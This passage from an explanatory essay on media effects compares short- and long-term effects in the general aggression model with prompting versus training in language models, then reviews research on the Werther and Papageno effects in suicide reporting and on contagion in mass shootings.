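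Kühn and colleagues criticise inferring long-term effects from short-term ones. They think priming lasts less than five minutes and may reverse afterwards, and they cite several studies of college students that failed to replicate the effect. If priming fades so quickly, it isn't obvious why repeating it thousands of times would change anyone lastingly.

A brief thought can still leave a lasting memory. Someone revising French vocabulary stops thinking about each word within seconds but may remember it for years. So even if priming is as brief as Kühn and colleagues believe, Anderson and Bushman could be right about rehearsal, though they would need separate evidence.

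Kühn and colleagues looked for lasting effects in their two-month trial. In one test, participants completed words, a common way of measuring how readily aggressive thoughts come to mind. The average score of those who played Grand Theft Auto rose from 0.11 to 0.19. It rose almost as much, from 0.12 to 0.19, in the control group that played nothing, so the rise among players is not evidence that the game had an effect.

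Defenders of the theory can reply that the participants were adults and that Bushman and Huesmann expected long-term effects to be greater in children. This is a reasonable defence, although Anderson and Bushman had said that habitual consumers of violent media become more aggressive, and they did not limit this claim to children. Defenders can also account for the vulnerability that Ferguson and Dyck emphasise, because Anderson and Bushman acknowledged in 2002 that genes affect learning, arousal and decisions, and the 2018 flowchart includes biological influences.

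But the theory is hard to refute because it can accommodate almost any cause. Any trait or feature of the situation can count as an input, the inputs act through three interacting routes, and the outcome may or may not be aggressive. This breadth makes the theory a useful checklist for designing a study. Its claim that repeated episodes change the person is much more specific, but it is also the part of the theory with the weakest evidence.

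### Context and weights

For language models, the distinction between a passing and a lasting effect is much clearer. A model's answer depends on its context and on its parameters, which researchers also call weights:

p(answer | context, weights)

Adding text changes only the model's context, and training changes only its weights. The context corresponds to the situation in Anderson and Bushman's theory, and the weights correspond to the person. The closest thing to the theory's internal state is the model's activations, the temporary values it computes from the context and weights while it processes text.

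Suppose a model with weights W gives a rude reply 2% of the time in an ordinary context C. A researcher could add a page of insults to the context, changing it to C⁺, or train the model on many such pages, changing its weights to W⁺.

| What the researcher does | What determines the answer | Chance of a rude reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C, W | 2% |
| Adds the page to the context | C⁺, W | 20% |
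| Deletes the page again | C, W | 2% |
| Trains on similar pages and shows none of them | C, W⁺ | 10% |

The probabilities in the first and third rows must be identical because the context and the weights are the same in both. Individual replies may still vary, since models usually pick words partly at random. A psychologist has to bring people back days or months later to find out whether an effect has lasted, and some will have dropped out by then. With a language model, the researcher can delete the page and ask again immediately.

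The percentages are arbitrary, and the formula doesn't imply that training has the stronger effect. A page of text in the context can change an answer more than thousands of training examples do. The strength of an effect is separate from how long it lasts, and an experiment that uses only prompting or only training can't compare the two methods.

### One belief, prompted and trained

Wu and colleagues used both methods with the same beliefs. Their experiments drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to that model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. The researchers trained ten models on about 343 short reactions for each of six beliefs. They tested the effect with a questionnaire that described everyday situations and offered six replies to each, one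 per belief.

The training covered only immediate reactions, but the models' choices also shifted on other questions, such as how people cope or what they remember. On these questions, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points from a baseline of 16.7%.

The researchers then put the belief in the prompts of models without this training. They tried a single sentence, a description of a person with the belief, and that description followed by 8 to 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt for each model raised the share by 6.7 to 21.4 points. This comparison somewhat favours the prompts, because the researchers chose the best one after seeing the results, and because the description named some of the patterns the questionnaire measured.

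The beliefs also affected behaviour outside the questionnaire. The following table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models answered "I don't know" or gave up on hard problems when the belief was "incapable" instead of "capable". The prompt columns give the largest effect among three prompts.

| Model | "I don't know", trained | "I don't know", prompted | Giving up, trained | Giving up, prompted |
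|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 27.2 |

Prompts made all four models give up more readily than training did. The prompts may work so well here because telling a model it is incapable is close to telling it to give up. Neither method had a consistently stronger effect on saying "I don't know", and in Qwen3-8B the prompts had hardly any effect on this.

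Training on "incapable" had not erased the models' knowledge of the answers. In the three models where the researchers checked this, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number of questions correctly when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was an option, the "incapable" version of Qwen3-8B gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3% on questions that both versions could answer correctly, compared with 3.6% for the "capable" version.

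Prompting and training may produce similar results in different ways. Wu and colleagues tested whether the models were just picking replies that resembled the text they had been given. After controlling for similarity, the trained belief still predicted the choices of nine of the ten trained models. For models that had only read the description, the effect nearly disappeared, with the coefficient falling from 0.28 to 0.02. This suggests the prompted models mostly matched the description, at least on the questionnaire, while training taught something more general. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimate for the trained models was imprecise.

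A change in the weights persists in every conversation, but its effect may be much easier to see in some than in others. During training, every model had a standing instruction to reply as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed this instruction, or replaced it with one describing a helpful assistant, the shift on the questionnaire fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The belief did not disappear in any of the ten models, but a test with only the assistant instruction would have underestimated it.

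These experiments tested beliefs about the self, not violence. The trained models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of a standard set of open-ended questions, and still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. The experiments therefore show that a belief can affect a model's behaviour by either route, but not that depicted harm would do the same. The finding that negative stories make models' moral judgements less accurate doesn't allow a comparison of the two routes either, because it covered only stories given in the context.

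### What a model keeps

Anderson and Bushman argue that passing circumstances and lasting personality both influence behaviour through the same internal state, and this has a fairly close counterpart in language models. Wu and colleagues measured how training on a belief changed a model's activations, using only questions about immediate reactions. They then added this change to the activations of a model that had not been trained on the belief. Its answers to the other questions moved towards the belief, by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Across three models, the largest shifts were 30% to 60% of those from training. A temporary change to the activations could thus partly reproduce the effect of a lasting change to the weights.

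The cycle of episodes also occurs within a single conversation, because the model's earlier replies stay in its context. A hostile answer at the start becomes part of the input for the next reply. Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations, so their results don't show whether a prompted belief would grow stronger or weaker over many exchanges.

The analogy fails between conversations. In Anderson and Bushman's theory, people have some chance of learning from every episode they take part in. A language model with fixed weights starts each conversation in the same state, however many hostile ones came before, because the context does not consolidate into memory by itself, as an experience may in a person. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. This can look like learning, but the effect disappears if someone deletes the notes. Deleting the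 messages that an AI agent has received from other agents likewise removes their effect.

The effect becomes lasting only if a developer trains on the conversations. This can happen deliberately, as in reinforcement learning, or by accident, if people post hostile conversations on the web and a developer later collects those pages for pretraining. Either way, the model's behaviour would then affect its personality, as the theory describes, but this would depend on a human decision.

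Another difference is that human priming fades within minutes even if nothing else happens, while text in a model's context has the same effect after five months as after five minutes, provided that nobody adds to the context or changes the weights. Adding more text to the conversation may dilute the effect.

Whether an effect is passing or lasting affects which human studies are relevant to training data. An experiment that shows adults a violent clip and tests them ten minutes later is most like putting a violent story in a model's context. For developers deciding whether to keep such stories in pretraining, evidence of lasting effects is more relevant, such as the longitudinal studies or David Hicks's finding that children could still reproduce some filmed acts after six months. Short-term laboratory experiments make up much of the research on violent media, but they are a poor guide to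 that decision even when their results are sound.

Bushman and Huesmann's explanation suggests an experiment. Early in pretraining, a model has learned few scripts, like a child, and later it has learned many. If the explanation carries over, a violent story in the context should affect the later version more, while a fixed amount of training on violent stories should affect the earlier version more. Developers often save copies of a model at intervals during pretraining, so researchers could run both tests on these copies, which is much easier than following children into adulthood.

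## Does the way suicide is reported change the number of deaths?

Most studies of media violence measure aggression with questionnaires or laboratory tasks. Researchers who study suicide can use death records, and since the 1970s they have compared the number of deaths before and after news reports of a suicide. They call a rise in deaths following such reports the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, who takes his own life. Authorities in Leipzig, Copenhagen and Italy banned the book amid rumours that readers were imitating him.

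Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries on its website.

### Front pages and death records

The sociologist David Phillips (1974) gave the effect its name in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*. For each suicide reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967, he compared the number of US suicides that month with an expected number, which was the average for the same month a year earlier and a year later. If a story appeared after the 23rd, he used the following month instead. For a death reported in early November 1965, the expected number was 1,652 (the average of 1,639 and 1,665), and the actual number was 1,710. Comparing the same month across years removes seasonal differences, and averaging the years before and after removes a steady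 trend.

Suicides exceeded the expected number after 26 of 33 stories, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Phillips estimated about 58 additional deaths per story when he also counted the following month.

He then tested whether the stories were responsible. Suicides were not higher than expected in the month before a story appeared. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the additional deaths occurred in that month, compared with 47% when it ran in the second half. Deaths also rose more when a story spent longer on the front page of the *New York Daily News*. In Britain, suicides fell by an average of 2.7% after American stories that the *Daily Mirror* did not carry, but rose by 13.5% after two that it put on its front page. Two stories are a very small sample, but the difference is hard to explain by anything that affected both countries.

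Grief was another possible explanation, so Phillips looked at the number of suicides after the deaths of eight American presidents. Suicides rose after five deaths and fell after three, which is no more than chance would produce.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in the 19th century that suggestion could only hasten suicides that would have happened anyway. If so, an equal fall should follow each rise in suicides after media reports. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, concludes that no such fall occurs and that the additional deaths would not otherwise have happened. It reports that the rise usually peaks within three days and levels off after about two weeks, though it sometimes lasts longer.

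### Celebrity deaths

When researchers extended the data on *New York Times* front pages to 1977, they found a significant rise in suicides only after those of celebrities, so much of the later research has focused on famous people. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled the best available studies of news reports.

| Type of report | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval |
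|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's suicide | 14 | 13% more in total | 8% to 18% |
| Celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | 11 | 30% more by the same method | 18% to 44% |
| Suicide in general | 5 | 0.2% more per additional article | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

The celebrity studies typically followed deaths for 28 days. Deaths rose by 17% in studies of entertainers and by 8% in studies of other celebrities, including some regional politicians whom much of the public would not have recognised.

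Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest several ways a report could do this. Readers may identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as an acceptable response to difficulties. They may also learn about a method, which can give someone already thinking about suicide a plan. Suppose a country normally has 500 suicides a month, 100 of them by the method a celebrity used. A 13% rise in all suicides would mean 65 more deaths, and a 30% rise in suicides by that method would account for only 30 of them. Information about the method would then explain only part of the rise, although the two percentages come from partly different studies.

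In all 11 studies behind the 30% figure, the media had reported the method of suicide. There was no comparison with celebrity suicides where the media left the method out, so we can't tell from the figure how many deaths journalists would prevent by omitting it.

All of this research compares suicides before and after a report. The simplest studies compare one period before with one period after. An interrupted time series uses many earlier weeks or months to project what would have happened without the report, which accounts for seasons and long-term trends. Neither method can rule out another cause at the same time. It is also hard to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself, since fans would grieve for a celebrity however tactfully newspapers reported the news. Evidence from Austria helps a little with this, because after the country's largest newspaper covered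 a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose most in the regions where it had the most readers.

The 13% may be too high, because studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record. Three of the 14 studies were about the same American actor, and the estimate fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of those three. Results varied widely between studies, so neither figure is a good prediction for any particular death.

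Earlier reviews differ on how consistent the evidence is. In 2005, Steven Stack combined 55 studies of news reports and found a Werther effect in only 36% of the results. Domaradzki's 2021 review, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, covered 108 papers and concluded that most support a causal relationship. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on who died and how journalists tell the story. The near-zero result for general reporting could also be an average of harmful, harmless and helpful articles, since none of the pooled studies separated reports that followed reporting guidelines from those that didn't.

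### Vienna's underground

Austria introduced media guidelines on suicide in 1987, and newspapers in Vienna then reported suicides on the city's underground less sensationally. According to the World Health Organization, suicides on the underground fell by 75% and suicides citywide by 20%. If people had instead died by suicide elsewhere in the city, the citywide total would have stayed the same.

But the fall in the total is too large to have come from the underground alone, unless a big share of the city's suicides happened there. If the share had been one in 20, a 75% fall in underground suicides would have lowered the total by less than 4%. Better reporting of other suicides may have contributed, and so may causes unrelated to newspapers.

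Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found only three studies with usable data on suicides before and after guidelines were introduced, one from Austria and two from Canada. Together they showed 3% fewer suicides afterward, with an interval from 16% fewer to 11% more. Austria had the largest fall, especially in regions where the media worked closely with the people promoting the guidelines. The guidelines were less successful in Canada, where some journalists opposed them.

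Even if the guidelines worked, their effect on annual deaths would be hard to see. A 13% rise that lasts a month adds about 1% to a year's suicides, so guidelines that prevented one such rise every year would lower the annual total by only about that much, far too small a change to detect in these studies. This is also a reason to doubt that changes in reporting caused the whole 20% fall in Vienna.

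### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Discussion of the Werther effect began with fiction, but most of the evidence concerns news. The best-known modern dispute about fiction involves *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series released on 31 March 2017, in which a teenage girl is bullied and raped and takes her own life. The final episode showed her death graphically. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* mentions research showing that suicide-related internet searches rose by 19% in the three weeks after the release. These included searches for methods and for crisis lines, so the rise could reflect harm, help or both.

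Jeffrey Bridge and his co-authors reported a significant increase in suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 after the series was released. The effect appeared in boys and lasted about nine months. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, objected that a story about a girl should affect girls more, and that suicide among boys was already rising quickly. After adjusting for national trends and for the correlation between one month's figure and the next, he found that the increase among boys in April was no larger than the one in March, before the series was available. He found no effect in later months. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April only, and the rise was not statistically significant.

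Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys might also identify with the girl's distress. Boys account for most suicide deaths in this age group, so an effect on them would be easier to detect in death records. Bridge and colleagues also suggested that advertising for the series could have had an effect before its release. In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer answered that the advertisements would then have to be about as harmful as the series, well beyond what one would predict from other research on contagion.

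The rise in March is a serious problem for Bridge's interpretation. But Romer's method could hide a lasting effect, because a model that predicts each month partly from the previous one may treat a continued rise as carried over from the month before. Romer was not sceptical of contagion in general. He had co-written a 2006 study of six American cities, which Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* presented as evidence that news coverage leads to further suicides.

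More analysis of the same deaths is unlikely to settle the argument. Phillips could look for a pattern across 33 stories, but Bridge and Romer had one series, released nationwide on one day. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) found only two studies of deaths after fictional portrayals in which the risk of bias was moderate or lower, and both studies were about *13 Reasons Why*.

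### Stories of coping

In 2010 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates fell after reports about people who had coped with a crisis, in areas where those reports reached a large share of the population. They named this the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who considers suicide when he thinks he has lost the woman he loves but changes his mind when others remind him of alternatives. Like most findings on the Werther effect, this was an association between coverage and deaths across whole regions.

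Researchers have since tested such stories in randomised trials. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues gave 172 psychiatric patients, nearly all in hospital, either an article about someone overcoming a suicidal crisis or an unrelated article (*Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, 2021). They measured suicidal thoughts before and after reading and again a week later. Braun, Till and colleagues ran a similar trial with 299 teenagers, who watched either a video of a boy getting help for suicidal thoughts or a video unrelated to mental health (*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, 2021). They followed the teenagers for four weeks.

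A 2022 meta-analysis of such trials, cited by the World Health Organization, found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* adds that these people benefit most, and that personal accounts of recovery have clearer benefits than other prevention messages. This is encouraging because vulnerable people are also most at risk from harmful reports.

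Random assignment makes these results stronger evidence of cause than the studies of death records, but the trials measured suicidal thoughts rather than deaths. Suicide is too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. A little over 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about one in 11,000, so a trial that followed 100,000 people from the general population for a year would record around nine deaths. The trials also compared a story about coping to unrelated material rather than to a report of a suicide, so they can't show how much better one way of reporting a death is than another.

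A 2017 song by the American rapper Logic may have reduced suicides. Its title was the phone number of the national crisis line. During the 34 days when the song attracted most attention, the line received about 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%). The study was an interrupted time series of a single song, so something else may have caused these changes, and nobody knows whether the additional callers were the people who would otherwise have died.

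The evidence comes largely from one network of researchers. Niederkrotenthaler worked on the 2010 study, the trials, the meta-analyses and the study of the song. He also co-led the writing of the World Health Organization's guide, so the guide is not an independent check on his findings.

### What the guidelines leave out and what they add

The World Health Organization's guide has 14 recommendations. Scotti Requena and colleagues estimated how much reporting changed on 13 of them after countries introduced guidelines. A ratio of 1.33 in the table would mean, for example, that the share of reports following a recommendation rose from 30% to 40%.

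| Recommendation | Ratio, after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave out or play down** | | |
| Method | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Location | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| Glamorising or normalising language | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.29 |
| Single or simple cause | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Sensational headline | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Prominent position and repetition | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
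| Photographs, recordings and links | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |
| Details of a suicide note | 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| **Add or take care over** | | |
| Where to find help | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
| Accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Stories of coping | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |
| Celebrity suicides | 1.79 | 0.82 to 3.91 |
| Interviews with bereaved people | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.06 |
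| Journalists' own wellbeing | Not measured | |

The guide's best-supported restriction on reporting is to omit the method. Besides the studies of celebrity suicides, the guide cites several studies in which deaths by a particular method rose after the media described that method. The advice to omit the location is based on imitative suicides after reports about well-known sites and on evidence from Vienna.

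Madelyn Gould and colleagues compared 48 clusters of teenage suicides with 95 similar communities where no cluster followed a suicide. Newspapers published an average of 7.4 stories about suicidal people after the first death in a cluster and 5.1 after a comparison death. The stories in cluster communities were also more likely to be on the front page and to have "suicide" or the method in the headline. Editors may have given more coverage to deaths that had already shaken a community, so the coverage need not have caused the clusters.

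The effects of glamorizing a suicide or explaining it too simply are harder to study because researchers have to judge which articles do so. According to the guide, an article that blames a suicide on a break-up encourages readers going through one to identify with the person who died. This is plausible, and avoiding single-cause explanations is also more accurate because suicide has many causes. In Australia, Jane Pirkis and colleagues found that suicides increased after repeated stories that described methods and reinforced public misconceptions, but such a study cannot isolate the effect of one sentence about a break-up. The case against printing photographs and suicide notes relies mainly on similar reasoning about identification and memory.

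Stories of coping are the only item that researchers have tested in several randomised trials. The song provides some evidence for giving details of a crisis line, although it told a hopeful story as well as advertising the number. The guide recommends facts over lists of myths, because readers tend to remember the myths. It also advises against flooding a community with articles about suicide, even well-meant ones. The advice on bereaved families and journalists' wellbeing is meant mostly to protect those people rather than to reduce suicides.

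Journalists clearly improved on three items: omitting the method, not blaming suicide on a single cause, and giving accurate facts. The ratios do not show how many reports comply. If 95% of articles already left out suicide notes, the ratio for notes could not rise above 1.05. A ratio of 3.48 for sources of help could mean a rise from only 4% of articles to 14%. The estimates also average over as many as 10 countries and regions. Some of these trained journalists, while others may have done little more than publish a document.

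The guidelines all allow journalists to report a suicide. A newspaper can report that a well-known singer has died by suicide, describe her work and print the number of a crisis line, without saying how or where she died. The evidence that this would save lives is observational, and no one has measured deaths after randomly assigning two versions of the same report. But the studies of celebrity suicides, the trials of stories about coping and the near-zero result for general reporting all suggest that the effect depends on how journalists tell a story, not only on whether they mention suicide. This approach is a precedent for people who handle other harmful subjects, including developers deciding whether to rewrite training text, because it changes how the facts are presented without removing the main fact.

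## Does publicity for mass killers lead to further attacks?

In 2019, a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and a day later another killed nine in Dayton, Ohio. In May 2022, attacks in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, came less than two weeks apart. None of these attacks appeared to be directly linked, according to The Trace (2023), but such clusters have led some researchers to suspect that mass killings are contagious, meaning that one makes another more likely for a while. If so, the effect presumably spreads through the news, since hardly any attackers have seen an earlier attack in person.

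### A background rate and a temporary rise

Seismologists study aftershocks with self-exciting models, which assume a background rate of events plus a temporary rise after each one. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted such a model to 176 American mass killings with firearms between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four victims. For each day, the model adds the background rate to a contribution from every earlier killing:

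expected killings = background + sum of n × (e^(−(d − 1)/T) − e^(−d/T))

Here d is the number of days since the earlier killing, n is the average number of further killings that one killing directly causes, and T is the average delay before they happen. The researchers fitted n and T to the actual dates. They used a running average of the data as the background, so that gradual change over the years would not look like contagion.

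The best estimates were n = 0.30 and T = 13 days. On the first day after a killing, contagion would add about 0.022 expected killings, compared with an overall average of 0.06 a day. On the fourteenth day it would add only 0.008. More than a third of the further killings would come after 13 days. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals from 0.12 to 0.56 for n and from 4 to 47 days for T.

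Killings caused by contagion can cause others in turn. If each killing directly causes an average of 0.3 more (n = 0.3), those cause 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which cause 0.027, and so on, for a total of 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43. A hundred killings with other causes would therefore lead to about 43 more, and contagion would account for 30% of the 143. At the two ends of the interval for n, each killing would lead to a total of 0.14 or 1.27 more, so the effect could be minor or could more than double the number of killings.

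Towers and colleagues found a similar effect for school shootings, with n = 0.22. Events close together in time were no closer geographically, as one would expect if national news spreads the contagion. They found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to attract much attention. But their estimate of n for those shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and its interval, from 0 to 0.62, is too wide to show that less sensational shootings are less contagious.

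### Could the clusters be chance?

Random events cluster too. The data include 232 mass killings, counting those without firearms, or one every 12.5 days on average. If the dates were random, another killing would follow within a day about 8% of the time, giving roughly 18 pairs as close together as El Paso and Dayton.

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the actual dates of the killings with 500 sets of random dates and found no evidence of short-term contagion. They also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention and again found none. They thought copying over longer periods was possible.

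Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that Lankford and Tomek's test, which counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one, was not sensitive enough to detect contagion. Contagion should produce more gaps of a few days and fewer gaps of just over a week, and these differences nearly cancel out over 14 days. Random dates would put 69% of killings within 14 days of the last, and the contagion model predicts 71%. The actual figure was also 71%, but 232 killings are far too few to distinguish 71% from 69%. Even without contagion, most killings would come within 14 days of the last, as Uvalde did after Buffalo.

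When Towers and colleagues counted the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better than the random-date model. It also did better on 102 killings from 2014 to 2017 that neither team had used before, which is probably the best evidence for contagion in the timing of attacks. The comparison on the original data was not quite fair, because only the contagion model let the background rate drift over the years. The 2015 analysis allowed the drift in both models and still favoured contagion.

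### Definitions and shared causes

Researchers don't agree on which attacks to count. *Epidemiology of Mass Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, 2024) reports that the FBI lists 462 incidents between 2000 and 2022, while a police training organisation with a similar definition lists 520.

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, fitted a self-exciting model, in which each shooting can raise the probability of later ones, to four datasets from the Brady Campaign (a gun-control advocacy group), Stanford University, the Gun Violence Archive and the magazine *Mother Jones*. Unlike Towers and colleagues, they did not assume a particular form for how contagion fades over time.

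| Dataset | Criterion | Incidents | Further incidents per incident | Share of these within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 3 or more shot | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 3 or more shot | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2020 | 4 or more shot | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| *Mother Jones*, 1999–2020 | 3 or more killed (originally 4) | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

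An estimate of 0.90 implies that each shooting leads, directly or indirectly, to about nine more, which is hard to believe. One likely reason the estimate is so high is that this model assumed a constant background rate. In the *Mother Jones* data, 40% of the shootings happened in the last five years of a 21-year period, and assuming a constant background rate tends to make such a rise look like contagion. Boyd and Molyneux acknowledge that a changing background rate might represent these data better.

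Using a running average to account for a changing background removes only slower changes in risk. Anything that raised the risk of attacks across the country for a few weeks, such as a bitter political dispute, could still produce the same clusters. Towers and colleagues accepted that they had tested for a pattern in time, not for an effect of the news.

*The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) included news coverage in its model. It found that mass public shootings had a strong effect on coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on later shootings. The results appeared to rule out strong contagion. *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent contagion among public mass killings but some evidence of a subtle effect, according to *Modeling Perpetrators'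 Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026).

### When a disaster fills the news

Coverage and shootings can rise together simply because shootings cause coverage. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, therefore looked for changes in coverage that were unrelated to American violence. They counted segments about shootings on ABC's evening news between 2006 and 2017, and compared them with disasters in other countries where many Americans live. After an earthquake abroad, the programme has less time for shootings. If fewer mass shootings follow, the reduced coverage is a plausible reason, because a foreign earthquake is unlikely to affect an American attacker's plans in any other way. Economists call this kind of outside influence an instrumental variable.

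Jetter and Walker concluded that more coverage leads to more mass shootings. An earlier version of their study, on data from 2013 to mid-2016, found that the effect lasted four to ten days. Their design uses disasters that push coverage of shootings off the air. This is better suited to showing cause than a study of timing alone, but it works only if disasters don't affect shootings in any other way. Disasters also displace other upsetting stories, which might affect shootings too.

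They also found that mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest past ones. A passing political dispute can't easily explain this, since the anniversary dates were set years earlier. The total number of murders did not change with coverage, so the news does not seem to have made people more violent overall.

### Imitation, fame and identification

One way publicity could encourage attacks is through generalized imitation, which Meindl and Ivy proposed as an explanation in 2017 and in which people learn to do something similar to what they have seen or read about, without necessarily copying it exactly. They need not admire the attacker or want attention. Jetter and Walker's results fit this explanation fairly well, as do the short-term clusters, if they are real.

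Some attackers may also want to be famous. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* argues that news coverage teaches such people that an attack is almost certain to bring attention. This would be vicarious reward, like the toys Rocky won in Bandura's television programme. The criminologist Adam Lankford estimated that seven mass killings between 2013 and 2017 brought the killers about $75 million worth of free coverage, according to The Independent.

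PsyPost's *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* (2019) reports that attackers who sought fame had more victims and were the subject of more *New York Times* articles. But attacks with more victims get more coverage whatever the motive, so this does not show that coverage encouraged anyone. Attackers' own statements are better evidence of motive, and Lankford and Madfis, in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, note that many have said they wanted fame or contacted news organisations to get it. Jetter and Walker looked for signs of fame-seeking in the timing of attacks around predictable events that crowd the news, such as the Super Bowl, and found none. This is a weak test, because someone who hopes to be remembered for years has little reason to care about one evening of competing news.

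Attackers usually die or go to prison, but this may discourage imitation less than expected, because many attackers are suicidal beforehand and may not regard death as a punishment. In Diouane and Silver's data on 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024, 128 of the attackers died at the scene.

Diouane and Silver estimate that each attack whose perpetrator survived led to 0.34 later attacks in which the perpetrator died, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.81. They suggest that arrests and trials keep survivors in the news longer. But their model allows only positive values, so an interval above zero is not evidence of an effect. Two hundred attacks in 58 years are also very little data for a model with ten parameters.

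Attackers may also identify with a particular predecessor. Lankford and Jason Silva studied copycats, attackers with a documented link to an earlier one. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*, they paired the copycats with random attackers from a set of 857 in 2,000 simulations. The copycats resembled their real role models in age and sex much more than chance would predict. They were also nearly three times as likely to attack a similar kind of place, according to ZME Science's *The dark connection between mass shooters and their deadly copycats*. This is similar to the affinity effect in language models, but the resemblance between copycats and their role models shows only whom attackers choose as role models, not whether they would have attacked without one.

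Nearly 80% of the copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A model that tests for a rise over two weeks would miss almost all of them. *When severe violence becomes a script* therefore argues that the two kinds of study don't contradict each other, because one tests whether attacks become more frequent and the other whether a particular attacker influenced another. Someone might have attacked anyway and copied only the form of the attack from a predecessor.

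Admirers can keep an attacker's reputation alive online during those years. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* documents several later attackers who praised the perpetrator in manifestos and posts, including one who urged readers to remember him and spread the message. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* describes an adolescent who used forums while planning an attack and may have got the idea there. Case studies can't show how many people read the same material and did nothing. They also can't show whether the forums created an interest in violence or attracted people who already had one.

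### Withholding names and faces

Lankford and Madfis propose that news organisations stop publishing attackers' names and faces but continue to report everything else. A newspaper could write "the 2016 Orlando shooter" and still describe his history and the warning signs people missed. In The Journalist's Resource, Lankford says these details matter for understanding warning signs, but nobody learns anything useful from a photograph of the attacker's face. Lankford and Madfis report in *Media Coverage of Mass Killers* that 149 experts have called for this policy, with an exception while police are searching for an escaped suspect.

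The proposal to withhold attackers' names differs from the guidelines on reporting suicide, which concentrate on leaving out the method. It makes most sense if attackers want fame. It might also make it harder for readers to identify with the attacker, although a detailed biography without a name still gives them someone to identify with. If the main problem is generalized imitation, withholding names would do little, because the attack would get as much coverage as before.

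Some journalists object that the public has a legitimate interest in who committed such a crime and why. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) doubts that audiences would accept anonymous attackers, and mentions a compromise from *Mother Jones* of using the name sparingly, limiting portraits and banning photographs that glorify the attacker. The Society of Professional Journalists' code doesn't settle the matter, because it calls for both seeking the truth and minimising harm (Editor & Publisher, *Do journalists deserve some blame for America's mass shootings*). Newspapers also can't control the forums where admirers share names and pictures.

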